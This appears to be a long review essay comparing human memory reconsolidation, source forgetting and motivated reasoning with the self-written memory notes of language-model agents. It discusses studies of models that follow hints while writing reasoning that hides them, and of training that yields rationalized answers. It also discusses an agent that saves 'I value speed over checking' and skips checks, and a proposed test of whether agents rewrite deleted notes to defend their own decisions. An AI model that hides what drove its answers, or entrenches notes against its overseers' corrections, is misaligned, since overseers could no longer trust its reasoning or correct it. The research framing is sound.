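The survey *AI Meets Brain* by Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) similarly contrasts the brain, where retrieving a memory opens a period in which it can change, with language models, which keep nothing from one run to the next.

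An agent with permission to edit its notes can do so at any time, not only during a special period. It usually reads a note before revising it, but only to find out what the note contains. A surprise doesn't automatically change a note either. If a payment goes wrong because the agent skipped a check, the note about speed stays the same unless something prompts the agent to correct it.

Reading a note looks more like fear extinction than reconsolidation, because it adds an influence that competes with the habits in the agent's weights without changing them. Fear tends to return outside the setting where extinction took place, and an agent's original behaviour likewise returns in a session where the note is not loaded.

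A machine could have a real counterpart to reconsolidation, though. *A Computational Model of Systems Memory Consolidation and Reconsolidation* (2017) describes an artificial neural network whose connections vary in stability. Recalling a memory destabilises the connections that hold it, and signals from a simulated hippocampus, the brain area that supports new memories, then restabilise them. If the modellers remove the hippocampus within a day or two of recall, the memory decays. A language model with the same mechanism would need weights that became unstable whenever it used them, which ordinary language models don't have.

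### Memory systems that change after retrieval

The file is a different matter, because developers can write software that changes it every time the agent reads it. Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Driven Memory Reconsolidation for Long-Term LLM Agents*, built such a system and named it REALM. It stores memories as points in a network and gives each link between them a weight of up to 1. After the agent answers a question, a language model looks at the memories it retrieved and decides which links to add, strengthen or weaken, with a confidence c between 0 and 1. For an existing link of weight w, the updates are:

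- strengthen: w becomes w + c(1 − w)
- weaken: w becomes w − c(w − w_min)

Here w_min is the lowest weight allowed. With a confidence of 0.5, strengthening raises a link from 0.6 to 0.8. If w_min is 0.1, weakening lowers it from 0.6 to 0.35. Each step is smaller when the link is near the limit it is moving toward, so one retrieval is unlikely to disrupt the whole network.

The step raised accuracy modestly, from 73.96% to 75.97% on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, and from 62.98% to 65.11% on LongMemEval, a similar test. LongMemEval has 500 questions, so the second gain is about ten more correct answers. The order of the LoCoMo questions made little difference.

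REALM at least partly resembles reconsolidation, because retrieval leaves a lasting change in what the agent stores. But Song and colleagues change only the links, not the content of each memory, so "I value speed over checking" would keep its wording however often the agent retrieved it. Retrieval also doesn't make the memories unstable. Nader and colleagues impaired rats' memory by blocking the second round of storage, whereas switching off REALM's updates would leave every memory as it was, and the agent would lose only the small improvement.

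The links could still matter for an agent's values. With ordinary files, reading a note every day does not make it more influential. In REALM, a note that the agent often uses alongside others could gain stronger links and so turn up more often in later tasks. This resembles Schwarz's point that each time people use something, it becomes easier to recall. Song and colleagues tested only whether the agent answered questions correctly, so the effect on the agent's behaviour is unknown.

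*ZenBrain* (Bering, 2026) describes a memory architecture whose design is closer to the biological theory. Its "ReconsolidationEngine" is meant to make a retrieved memory changeable and then measure the prediction error. Depending on the size of the error, the engine is supposed to confirm the memory, edit part of it, integrate the new information or store a separate episode. It should also save a copy of the original so that someone can undo the change. Another component is meant to protect established memories by letting only large prediction errors overwrite them.

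In a corrected version from October 2026, Bering reports that parts of this do not work in the production system. The engine tries to write to database columns that do not exist, so it stores no record of its updates, and the undo function restores nothing. Other code changes the stored facts outside the engine. No code creates the records that the protective component needs to judge how firmly established a memory is. ZenBrain therefore has a design for reconsolidation but no working example of the full mechanism. Its benchmark scores are not evidence that the mechanism works, because Bering obtained them with a simpler retrieval program instead of the full architecture.

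### Testing for a window of change

A behavioural test could reveal whether recall makes an agent's memory easier to change, whatever the developers call their software. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (Ding and Wu, 2026) presents MEMPROBE, a test that seems designed for this. It applies four kinds of experiment from psychology, including one on the reconsolidation window, to six memory systems.

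In the reconsolidation episodes, the agent stores a fact, the conversation brings it up again, and new evidence appears. For example, the stored fact might be that a team meets at nine. The time is mentioned again, and then a colleague guesses that the meeting may move to ten. A good system should accept a confirmed change but not a guess. Across 14 such episodes, the systems answered between 45% and 89% of the questions correctly, compared with 91% for a model that could read the whole conversation.

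These scores do not show that any system has a window. To show one in rats, Nader and colleagues needed some that did not recall the memory and some that received the drug six hours late. The equivalent here would be running the same episode with and without the reminder, and with different amounts of conversation between the reminder and the new evidence. Ding and Wu report no such comparison. They also found that systems' scores on the four kinds of experiment were closely correlated (0.93 on average), and conclude that the scores largely reflect general competence. MEMPROBE uses the reconsolidation window's name and order of events, but its results provide little evidence about the mechanism.

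### When rewriting damages a memory

Many agents rewrite their notes, but usually because something new has happened. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of repeated rewriting in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. They took 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could already solve without notes. The model was given the correct solutions and went through the puzzles one at a time, updating a file of general lessons after each. After repeated rounds, its accuracy on the same puzzles fell from 100% to about 54%. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, accuracy stayed at 100%.

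The problem extended beyond those 19 puzzles. On a larger set of 33, GPT-5.4 solved every puzzle at least once in ten attempts without notes, but only 20 of them after ten rounds of updating the notes. Stronger agents that managed their own files also got worse in the end. GPT-5.5 started at 78% without memory, peaked at 80%, and fell to 68% after 400 steps.

Zhang and colleagues then restricted what GPT-5.4 could do with its lessons in a longer run:

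| What the model could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite earlier lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the earlier ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with the earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the original solutions and write no lessons | 76.6% |

They single out rewriting as the most damaging step, but the figures also show a second problem that is nearly as large. When the model could only add lessons, hiding the earlier ones raised accuracy by 20 points, even though the model could not alter them in either case. The old lessons apparently distorted the new ones. Reconsolidation theory describes the reverse, in which new information changes an old memory.

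This process shares one important feature with reconsolidation, since the agent stores an old memory again in a different form. But new experience, rather than recall, triggers the rewriting, and the old text never becomes unstable. A better human comparison, which Zhang and colleagues also make, is a story that loses its details as someone retells it. Notes that broaden a user's request go wrong in much the same way.

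It is unclear whether rewriting would degrade values as much as puzzle lessons. GPT-4o's stated values survived Stroganov's long run of rewrites, but its weights probably supported them. Repeated rewriting might weaken a note that went against the model's trained habits, or remove the conditions that limited the note.

### Forgetting where an idea came from

A memory can also gain influence without any change to its content, if people stop connecting it with its source. In 1951, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles that they attributed either to a trustworthy source, such as the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, or to an untrustworthy one, such as the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. At first, the trusted sources changed more opinions. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, partly because students had moved towards the views they had originally discounted, a delayed gain known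 as the sleeper effect.

Two years later, Herbert Kelman and Hovland found that reminding people of the source brought the difference back. People no longer thought of the source along with the message, but they had not entirely forgotten it. Later experiments did not always find a sleeper effect. It appears more reliably when people take in the message before learning that its source is untrustworthy.

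An agent can lose the source of a statement when it writes a note. Suppose an annoyed user says "stop checking everything" and the agent saves "I value speed over checking". In the next session, the agent can't tell that the line came from one person in a bad mood. The line also looks like the agent's own conclusion, and Wang and Koch found that models generally give more weight to a position presented as their own earlier judgment.

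Ding and Wu's results suggest that this kind of loss is common. They asked the six memory systems where a piece of information had come from and whether it had been accepted. The best two answered 64.5% of these questions correctly, close to the 66.1% for a model given the full conversation. The worst, Mem0, answered 17.7% correctly.

They also checked each wrong answer about a source by hand to find the cause. In six to nine cases per system, the source was in the retrieved text but the model failed to use it. These cases match Kelman and Hovland's finding more closely, and a reminder might help with them. In other cases, once for the system Cognee and 20 times for Mem0, the retrieved text no longer contained the source. A reminder can't help an agent if its files no longer contain the information.

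People discount a doubtful message at first and are influenced by it later, as they forget its source, but a note that never recorded its source can have its full effect on an agent in the next session. Ding and Wu did not test whether a missing source makes an agent more likely to act on a claim. A simple experiment would compare "I value speed over checking" with the same line followed by "an annoyed user asked for this once, about one file".

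Recording the source would at least give the agent a reason to discount the note, but it might not be enough. Shen and colleagues found that memory systems kept supplying an old policy even when its entry marked it as no longer valid.

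## Motivated reasoning in people and machines

A change of attitude could also last because the person keeps defending it. Motivated reasoning is reasoning toward a conclusion the reasoner wants to reach. If an agent reasoned this way about its own note "I value speed over checking", it might explain away evidence against the note, or write it again after someone deleted it.

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) divides the motives that affect reasoning into two kinds. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, so they think harder and use the methods they consider best. Those with a directional goal want a particular answer and favour the memories and rules most likely to lead to it. In one study that Kunda reviews, heavy caffeine users who read that caffeine promotes a disease listed fewer strengths in the research than readers whom the finding didn't threaten.

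In Kunda's account, people can't believe whatever they like, because they need a justification that would convince a neutral observer. They search their memory for one and don't notice that the search is one-sided. When researchers led students to think that introversion was desirable, the students were quicker to recall times when they had been introverted. But extraverts still rated themselves as much more extraverted than introverts did. The same limit would explain why students who argued for higher fees in the 39-laboratory replication still opposed them on average.

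### How defending a view could preserve it

In Kunda's account, people in the essay experiment want to conclude that they are not fools. The student who argued for higher fees can reach that conclusion by deciding that higher fees are not so bad. Suppose a friend tells her a month later that higher fees would keep poorer students away. She thinks of her own arguments first, then looks for weak points in his and finds some. She now has reasons that were not in the essay, and her new opinion might survive even if she forgot writing the essay.

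This would explain how self-persuasion could last, but Kunda's review covers how people reach conclusions, not how long they keep them. The evidence that self-persuasion lasts for months is also thin. If the explanation is right, the student should defend higher fees less when she has some other reason to think well of herself.

People can search their memories one-sidedly without a motive. Students asked whether they were extraverted recalled more extraverted behaviour, and rated themselves as more extraverted, than students asked whether they were introverted. Kunda suggests that a goal may only lead people to ask themselves such a question, and that ordinary habits of thought then produce the bias. A note or prompt that contains a leading question could have the same effect on a language model, whether or not the model has motives.

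### Evidence that discomfort drives the change

The main evidence for a motive in the essay experiment comes from studies that changed how people explained their discomfort. In *Dissonance and the pill* (1974), Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper gave 77 male students a pill, supposedly for a separate experiment, and had them write essays against their own views. They told some students that the pill would make them tense, others that it would relax them, and the rest that it would have no side effects.

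Among students who expected no side effects, those who had a choice about writing the essay changed their attitudes more than those who had little choice. This difference almost disappeared among students who expected the pill to make them tense, presumably because they blamed the pill for their discomfort. It grew among students who expected the pill to relax them, who could not blame it for their tension. Bem's theory does not easily explain this result, because the behaviour from which students could infer their attitudes was the same regardless of what they believed about the pill.

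In 1978, Cooper, Zanna and Taves gave people real drugs. Those who took a mild sedative changed their attitudes little after writing the essay, and those who took a mild stimulant changed them more.

Claude Steele and Liu asked why people feel discomfort after acting against their own views. In *Dissonance processes as self-affirmation* (1983), they had people do this, then had some of them complete a questionnaire about a value that mattered to them. These people did not change their attitudes to fit what they had done. People who completed the same questionnaire but did not care about the value changed theirs, so the questionnaire was not simply a distraction. Affirming the value did not resolve the conflict between attitude and behaviour, so Steele and Liu concluded that people in these experiments are not seeking consistency. They seem to want to think well of themselves, and any good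 reason to do so is enough.

Later studies found limits to this effect. *When bad things happen to good feedback* argues that affirming a value can increase dissonance if the person has just violated that value, as when a student affirms her honesty after telling a lie. In *The reinstatement of dissonance and psychological discomfort following failed affirmations*, people received feedback that contradicted the value they had affirmed, and both the discomfort and the attitude change returned.

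Cohen, Aronson and Steele (2000) reported in *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence* that self-affirmation also made people's evaluations of evidence less biased. This supports the prediction about the student, but it does not show that an attitude she had argued herself into would fade sooner.

The pill study now looks weaker than it did in 1974. It had about 13 students in each of its six groups, and it relied on the effect of choice, which Vaidis and colleagues failed to reproduce. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Sleegers, a member of the replication team, said the effect of writing the essay tends to support the theory's core hypothesis, while Vaidis questioned whether the essay experiment provides robust evidence for dissonance.

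### Different conclusions without different motives

An older objection to research on motivated reasoning is that people may judge evidence differently because they started with different beliefs. The psychologists Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand make a similar argument about studies of political reasoning. Democrats and Republicans differ both in what they already believe and in what they want to be true, and either could explain why they judge evidence differently.

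Suppose a study finds that higher fees improve teaching. Before reading it, a student who supports higher fees thinks there is a 90% chance that this is true, and an opponent thinks there is a 10% chance. Both give the study a 50% chance of being sound. A sound study always gets the right answer, and an unsound one is no better than a coin toss. If p is the reader's earlier belief, the chance that the study is sound, given its result, is:

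0.5p ÷ (0.5p + 0.5 × 0.5)

This comes to 64% for the supporter and 17% for the opponent. The opponent now thinks much less of the study, although she has no wish to protect her opinion and has followed the rules of probability exactly.

Her belief that higher fees improve teaching also rises, from 10% to 25%, and the supporter's rises from 90% to 96%, so both move towards the study's conclusion. Harsh criticism of an unwelcome study is therefore weak evidence of a motive. A reader who moved away from the study's conclusion would be harder to explain without one, at least in a model this simple.

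Kunda accepts that many individual studies are open to this objection. She replies that the few researchers who tried to rule out earlier beliefs got similar results, and that beliefs alone cannot explain why attitude change depends on physical arousal. Her second argument relies on research like the pill study, so doubts about the effect of choice weaken it too. The experiments on introversion avoid part of the problem, because the researchers decided which trait would seem desirable. Even in these experiments, a student who had always done well could reasonably infer that she was somewhat introverted after learning that introverts do well.

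### Models with and without a side to take

The simplest way to look for motivated reasoning in language models is to repeat the human experiments on them. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four studies of political opinion with ten models. In one of the original studies, people read about a 2007 energy law, and the opinions of those who expected to have to justify their party affiliation later moved towards their party's position. The models received the same information and instructions as the participants, without being told to play a person.

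The models did not reproduce the human pattern. Pate and colleagues correlated the averages for people with those for models across the versions of each study. The highest correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini on the energy law, but the same model scored −0.26 on a study about oil drilling and immigration. Many comparisons were impossible because the models often declined to give an opinion.

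These results show that a model doesn't automatically copy human partisanship. They are weaker evidence on whether models can reason towards a desired conclusion, because a model without a party has nothing to justify when a prompt mentions party affiliation.

A persona can give a model a side to favour. Pate and colleagues cite work by Saloni Dash and colleagues in which models given traits such as a political affiliation showed biases similar to motivated reasoning. But a persona can also change a model's reasoning for other reasons. In *Bias Runs Deep* (2023), telling a model to answer as a physically disabled person lowered its reasoning scores by an average of 33% compared with an able-bodied persona. The model was applying a stereotype, since a disabled person has no interest in getting the answers wrong. To show motivated reasoning, a model's errors would have to favour the persona's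 side. Even then, the side would come from the prompt, and if the weights were fixed, it would disappear when the prompt was removed.

### What probes detect before and after the reasoning

A model can also favour an answer because of a hint and then write reasoning that never mentions the hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) studied this in *Catching rationalization in the act*, using three small open models: Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. They asked each multiple-choice question once without a hint, then once with a hint towards each possible answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, they called its reasoning "motivated".

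One kind of hint said that an expert favoured the answer, another hid the answer in a formatting tag, and a third presented the answer as the model's own earlier reply. The third kind caused the most switching, which fits Wang and Koch's finding that models generally give more weight to a position labelled as their own. However, the prompt for that hint also asked the model to explain its reasoning, whereas the others asked it to think step by step, so the request to explain may account for some of the difference.

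Mirtaheri and Belkin then trained probes to predict the outcome from the models' internal numbers, using only cases in which the written reasoning did not appear to mention the hint. The probes made two kinds of prediction:

- **Before the model wrote anything:** They predicted whether it would switch to the hinted answer, with an accuracy score (AUC) of 65% to 82%. This is how often a probe gives a higher score to a random case with a switch than to a random case without one, so guessing would get 50%.
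- **After the model finished reasoning:** They identified the hinted answer more than 86% of the time in Qwen and Gemma, where guessing would get 20% to 25%. Accuracy was lower in Llama but still well above chance.

At the end, other probes could also help tell whether a model had switched to the hinted answer or would have chosen it anyway. They did this better than GPT-5 nano did from reading the full written reasoning, although the advantage was small for Llama.

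In one example, the hinted answer was detectable in Qwen with 99% accuracy at the start of the reasoning, close to undetectable in the middle, and detectable with 95% accuracy near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer.

The early predictions suggest that the written reasoning often doesn't decide the answer, but they don't show that the model had already chosen an answer to defend. A probe might partly detect how unsure the model is about a question, since an unsure model is more likely to follow a hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin say they don't yet know which features the probes use, or whether those features cause the switching. The hinted answer was also easy to detect when the model rejected it, so finding it in the model's internal numbers is not evidence that the model prefers it.

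A model can reasonably follow an expert's hint, because the hint is evidence. But it looks like a person rationalizing when it gives other reasons for its answer and leaves the hint out. Howe and Carroll found in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) that reinforcement learning can also produce reasoning that justifies a rewarded answer.

### Simulated people with a theory built in

Another approach is to write a psychological theory into an agent's instructions. Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, used Google's Gemma 2 to simulate people in three classic experiments. Each simulated person had a personality, childhood memories and one of four ways of deciding what to do:

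- The Festinger version listed its attitudes and beliefs, looked for conflicts among them and its behaviour, and chose a way to resolve any serious conflict.
- The Aronson version did the same, but only for conflicts that threatened its view of itself as moral or competent.
- The Bem version asked what kind of person it was, what kind of situation it was in, and what such a person would do.
- The minimal version had none of these steps.

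The first experiment was Brehm's choice between two objects, and the second was Festinger and Carlsmith's dull task, with payments of $5 and $200 instead of $1 and $20. In the third, participants learned that they would have to eat a dead earthworm, waited ten minutes, and then heard that they could measure it instead. Most people in the original study still ate it. Matyas and colleagues ran 50 simulations per condition:

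| Version | Rise in rating of chosen object, hard choice | Same, easy choice | Rating of dull task, low pay | Same, high pay | Ate the worm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original human studies | 0.86 | 0.47 | 1.35 | −0.05 | 80% |
| Festinger | 1.18 | 0.15 | 0.92 | 0.09 | 60% |
| Aronson | 1.55 | 0.29 | 0.77 | 0.39 | 78% |
| Bem | 1.45 | −0.50 | 0.94 | −0.02 | 86% |
| Minimal | 0.20 | 0.02 | 1.15 | 1.33 | 0% |

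All three theories reproduced the classic effects and the minimal version did not. The minimal version rated the dull task at 0.40 in the control condition and above 1 after agreeing to praise it for money, but lower pay did not produce a higher rating. Matyas and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the result when they say that the minimal version showed no attitude change at all.

The agreement with human results is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers adjusted the simulations until the known effects appeared. At first, some simulated people treated the dull task as meditation, and others objected to the worm experiment on ethical grounds. The researchers then added memories that the task was tedious and that $5 was very little money. For the Festinger version, they also wrote in the instructions that people usually rationalise what they have done. Matyas and colleagues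 conclude that these rules are enough to produce the effects, not that people or ordinary language models follow them.

The Bem version had no step for detecting conflict or relieving discomfort, yet it matched the human pattern in all three experiments. That pattern alone is therefore not evidence of a motive in either a model or a person.

The researchers also tried self-affirmation. At first, writing about personal values increased attitude change because it made the simulated people more aware of the standards they were about to violate. After the researchers chose the values, such as helpfulness, and adjusted the scenarios, affirmation reduced attitude change in all three versions.

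The simulation produces something close to a self-written note. In one example, a simulated participant called Priya agrees to praise the dull task for $5. Her Festinger rules, which are meant to represent discomfort, detect a conflict and settle it with the thought that $5 is a reasonable amount for a quick favour. The software saves this thought as text in her memory, where it can influence what she does next.

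Matyas and colleagues did not report whether such thoughts had lasting effects. Each simulation continued with a scene one hour later, but the published results cover only the experiment itself. They also did not delete a saved thought to see whether the rules would produce it again.

### How models respond to conflicting evidence

If models were motivated to defend their opinions, they should resist contrary evidence or even adopt more extreme opinions in response to it. Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, asked four models, including GPT-4o and Grok-3, to rate their agreement with 12 health claims on a seven-point scale. Some claims were clearly false, such as that vaccines cause autism. Others overstated a real effect or made a reasonable point in absolute terms.

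Each model then saw its own rating and reasoning again, along with a claim meant to contradict them. The supposed source ranged from an anonymous Reddit user (a = 1) to the World Health Organization (a = 4), and the evidence from a small pilot study (e = 1) to a large randomised trial (e = 4). Qi and Lerman measured how easily the model moved:

trust elasticity = shift towards the new claim ÷ (a × e)

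A two-point shift scores 2 if a Reddit user citing a pilot study caused it, but 2 ÷ 16 = 0.125 if the World Health Organization citing a large trial did. A negative score means the model moved further from the new claim, which psychologists call a backfire effect.

Average scores for the clearly false claims were close to zero, from 0.02 to 0.26 across models. Every model averaged higher on the other two kinds of claim. The appendix describes some results as strong backfire effects, but this contradicts the main text and most of the figures. Only five of the 48 averages for a single model on a single claim are negative, and the lowest is −0.16.

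The models were less firm about false claims than their near-zero scores suggest. Dividing by a × e makes shifts in response to strong sources look small, but the appendix reports shifts of up to two points when the source was the World Health Organization.

These models mostly behaved like the opponent of higher fees in the worked example, who moves towards new evidence even if she distrusts it. They did so even though the prompt reminded them of their own verdict and reasons, so the experiment gives little sign of a motive to defend an opinion. It can't rule out such a motive, because Qi and Lerman did not show the models the same verdict attributed to someone else. The models also wrote the opposing claims themselves, so it is hard to compare how firmly different models held their opinions.

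### Rationalization, trained tendencies and self-protection

The word "motivated" has three meanings in this research. A model may write reasons that hide what led to its answer, as Mirtaheri and Belkin's models did. Training may also give a model a tendency to reach certain answers and justify them, as Howe and Carroll showed. In the third sense, a model would be protecting a view of itself, which neither of the first two requires.

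None of these studies demonstrated such a motive in a language model. Matyas and colleagues wrote the motive into the rules of the Aronson version. GPT-4o shifted more after a "choice" to praise Putin, which resembles self-protection, but the model may only have been imitating people.

Tests for a motive in people are also difficult to use on models. Researchers can measure signs of a person's arousal separately from what the person says, and can reduce the arousal with a sedative. Models have no obvious equivalent of arousal, and a model that has read about self-affirmation could give the expected answers even if it has no need to think well of itself.

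None of these studies tested whether rationalization, a trained tendency or self-protection makes a self-written note last, but each could do so in a different way. An agent asked to explain "I value speed over checking" might save its explanation in another file. The reasons would then remain after someone deleted the original line, even if the agent had no motive to keep them. A trained tendency to hurry would also survive the deletion, but it would be in the weights even if the agent had never written the note.

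A student who wants to feel sensible about her essay still remembers writing it, but an agent with fixed weights could have a self-protective motive to justify a hasty decision only if some record of the decision were still in its context. An experimenter could therefore delete the agent's note justifying the decision, leave the record, and see whether the agent wrote the note again. If it did so more often when the record attributed the decision to it than when the same record attributed the decision to another agent, that would be some evidence of self-protection. However, a learned habit of writing like someone who defends their own decisions could produce the same result.
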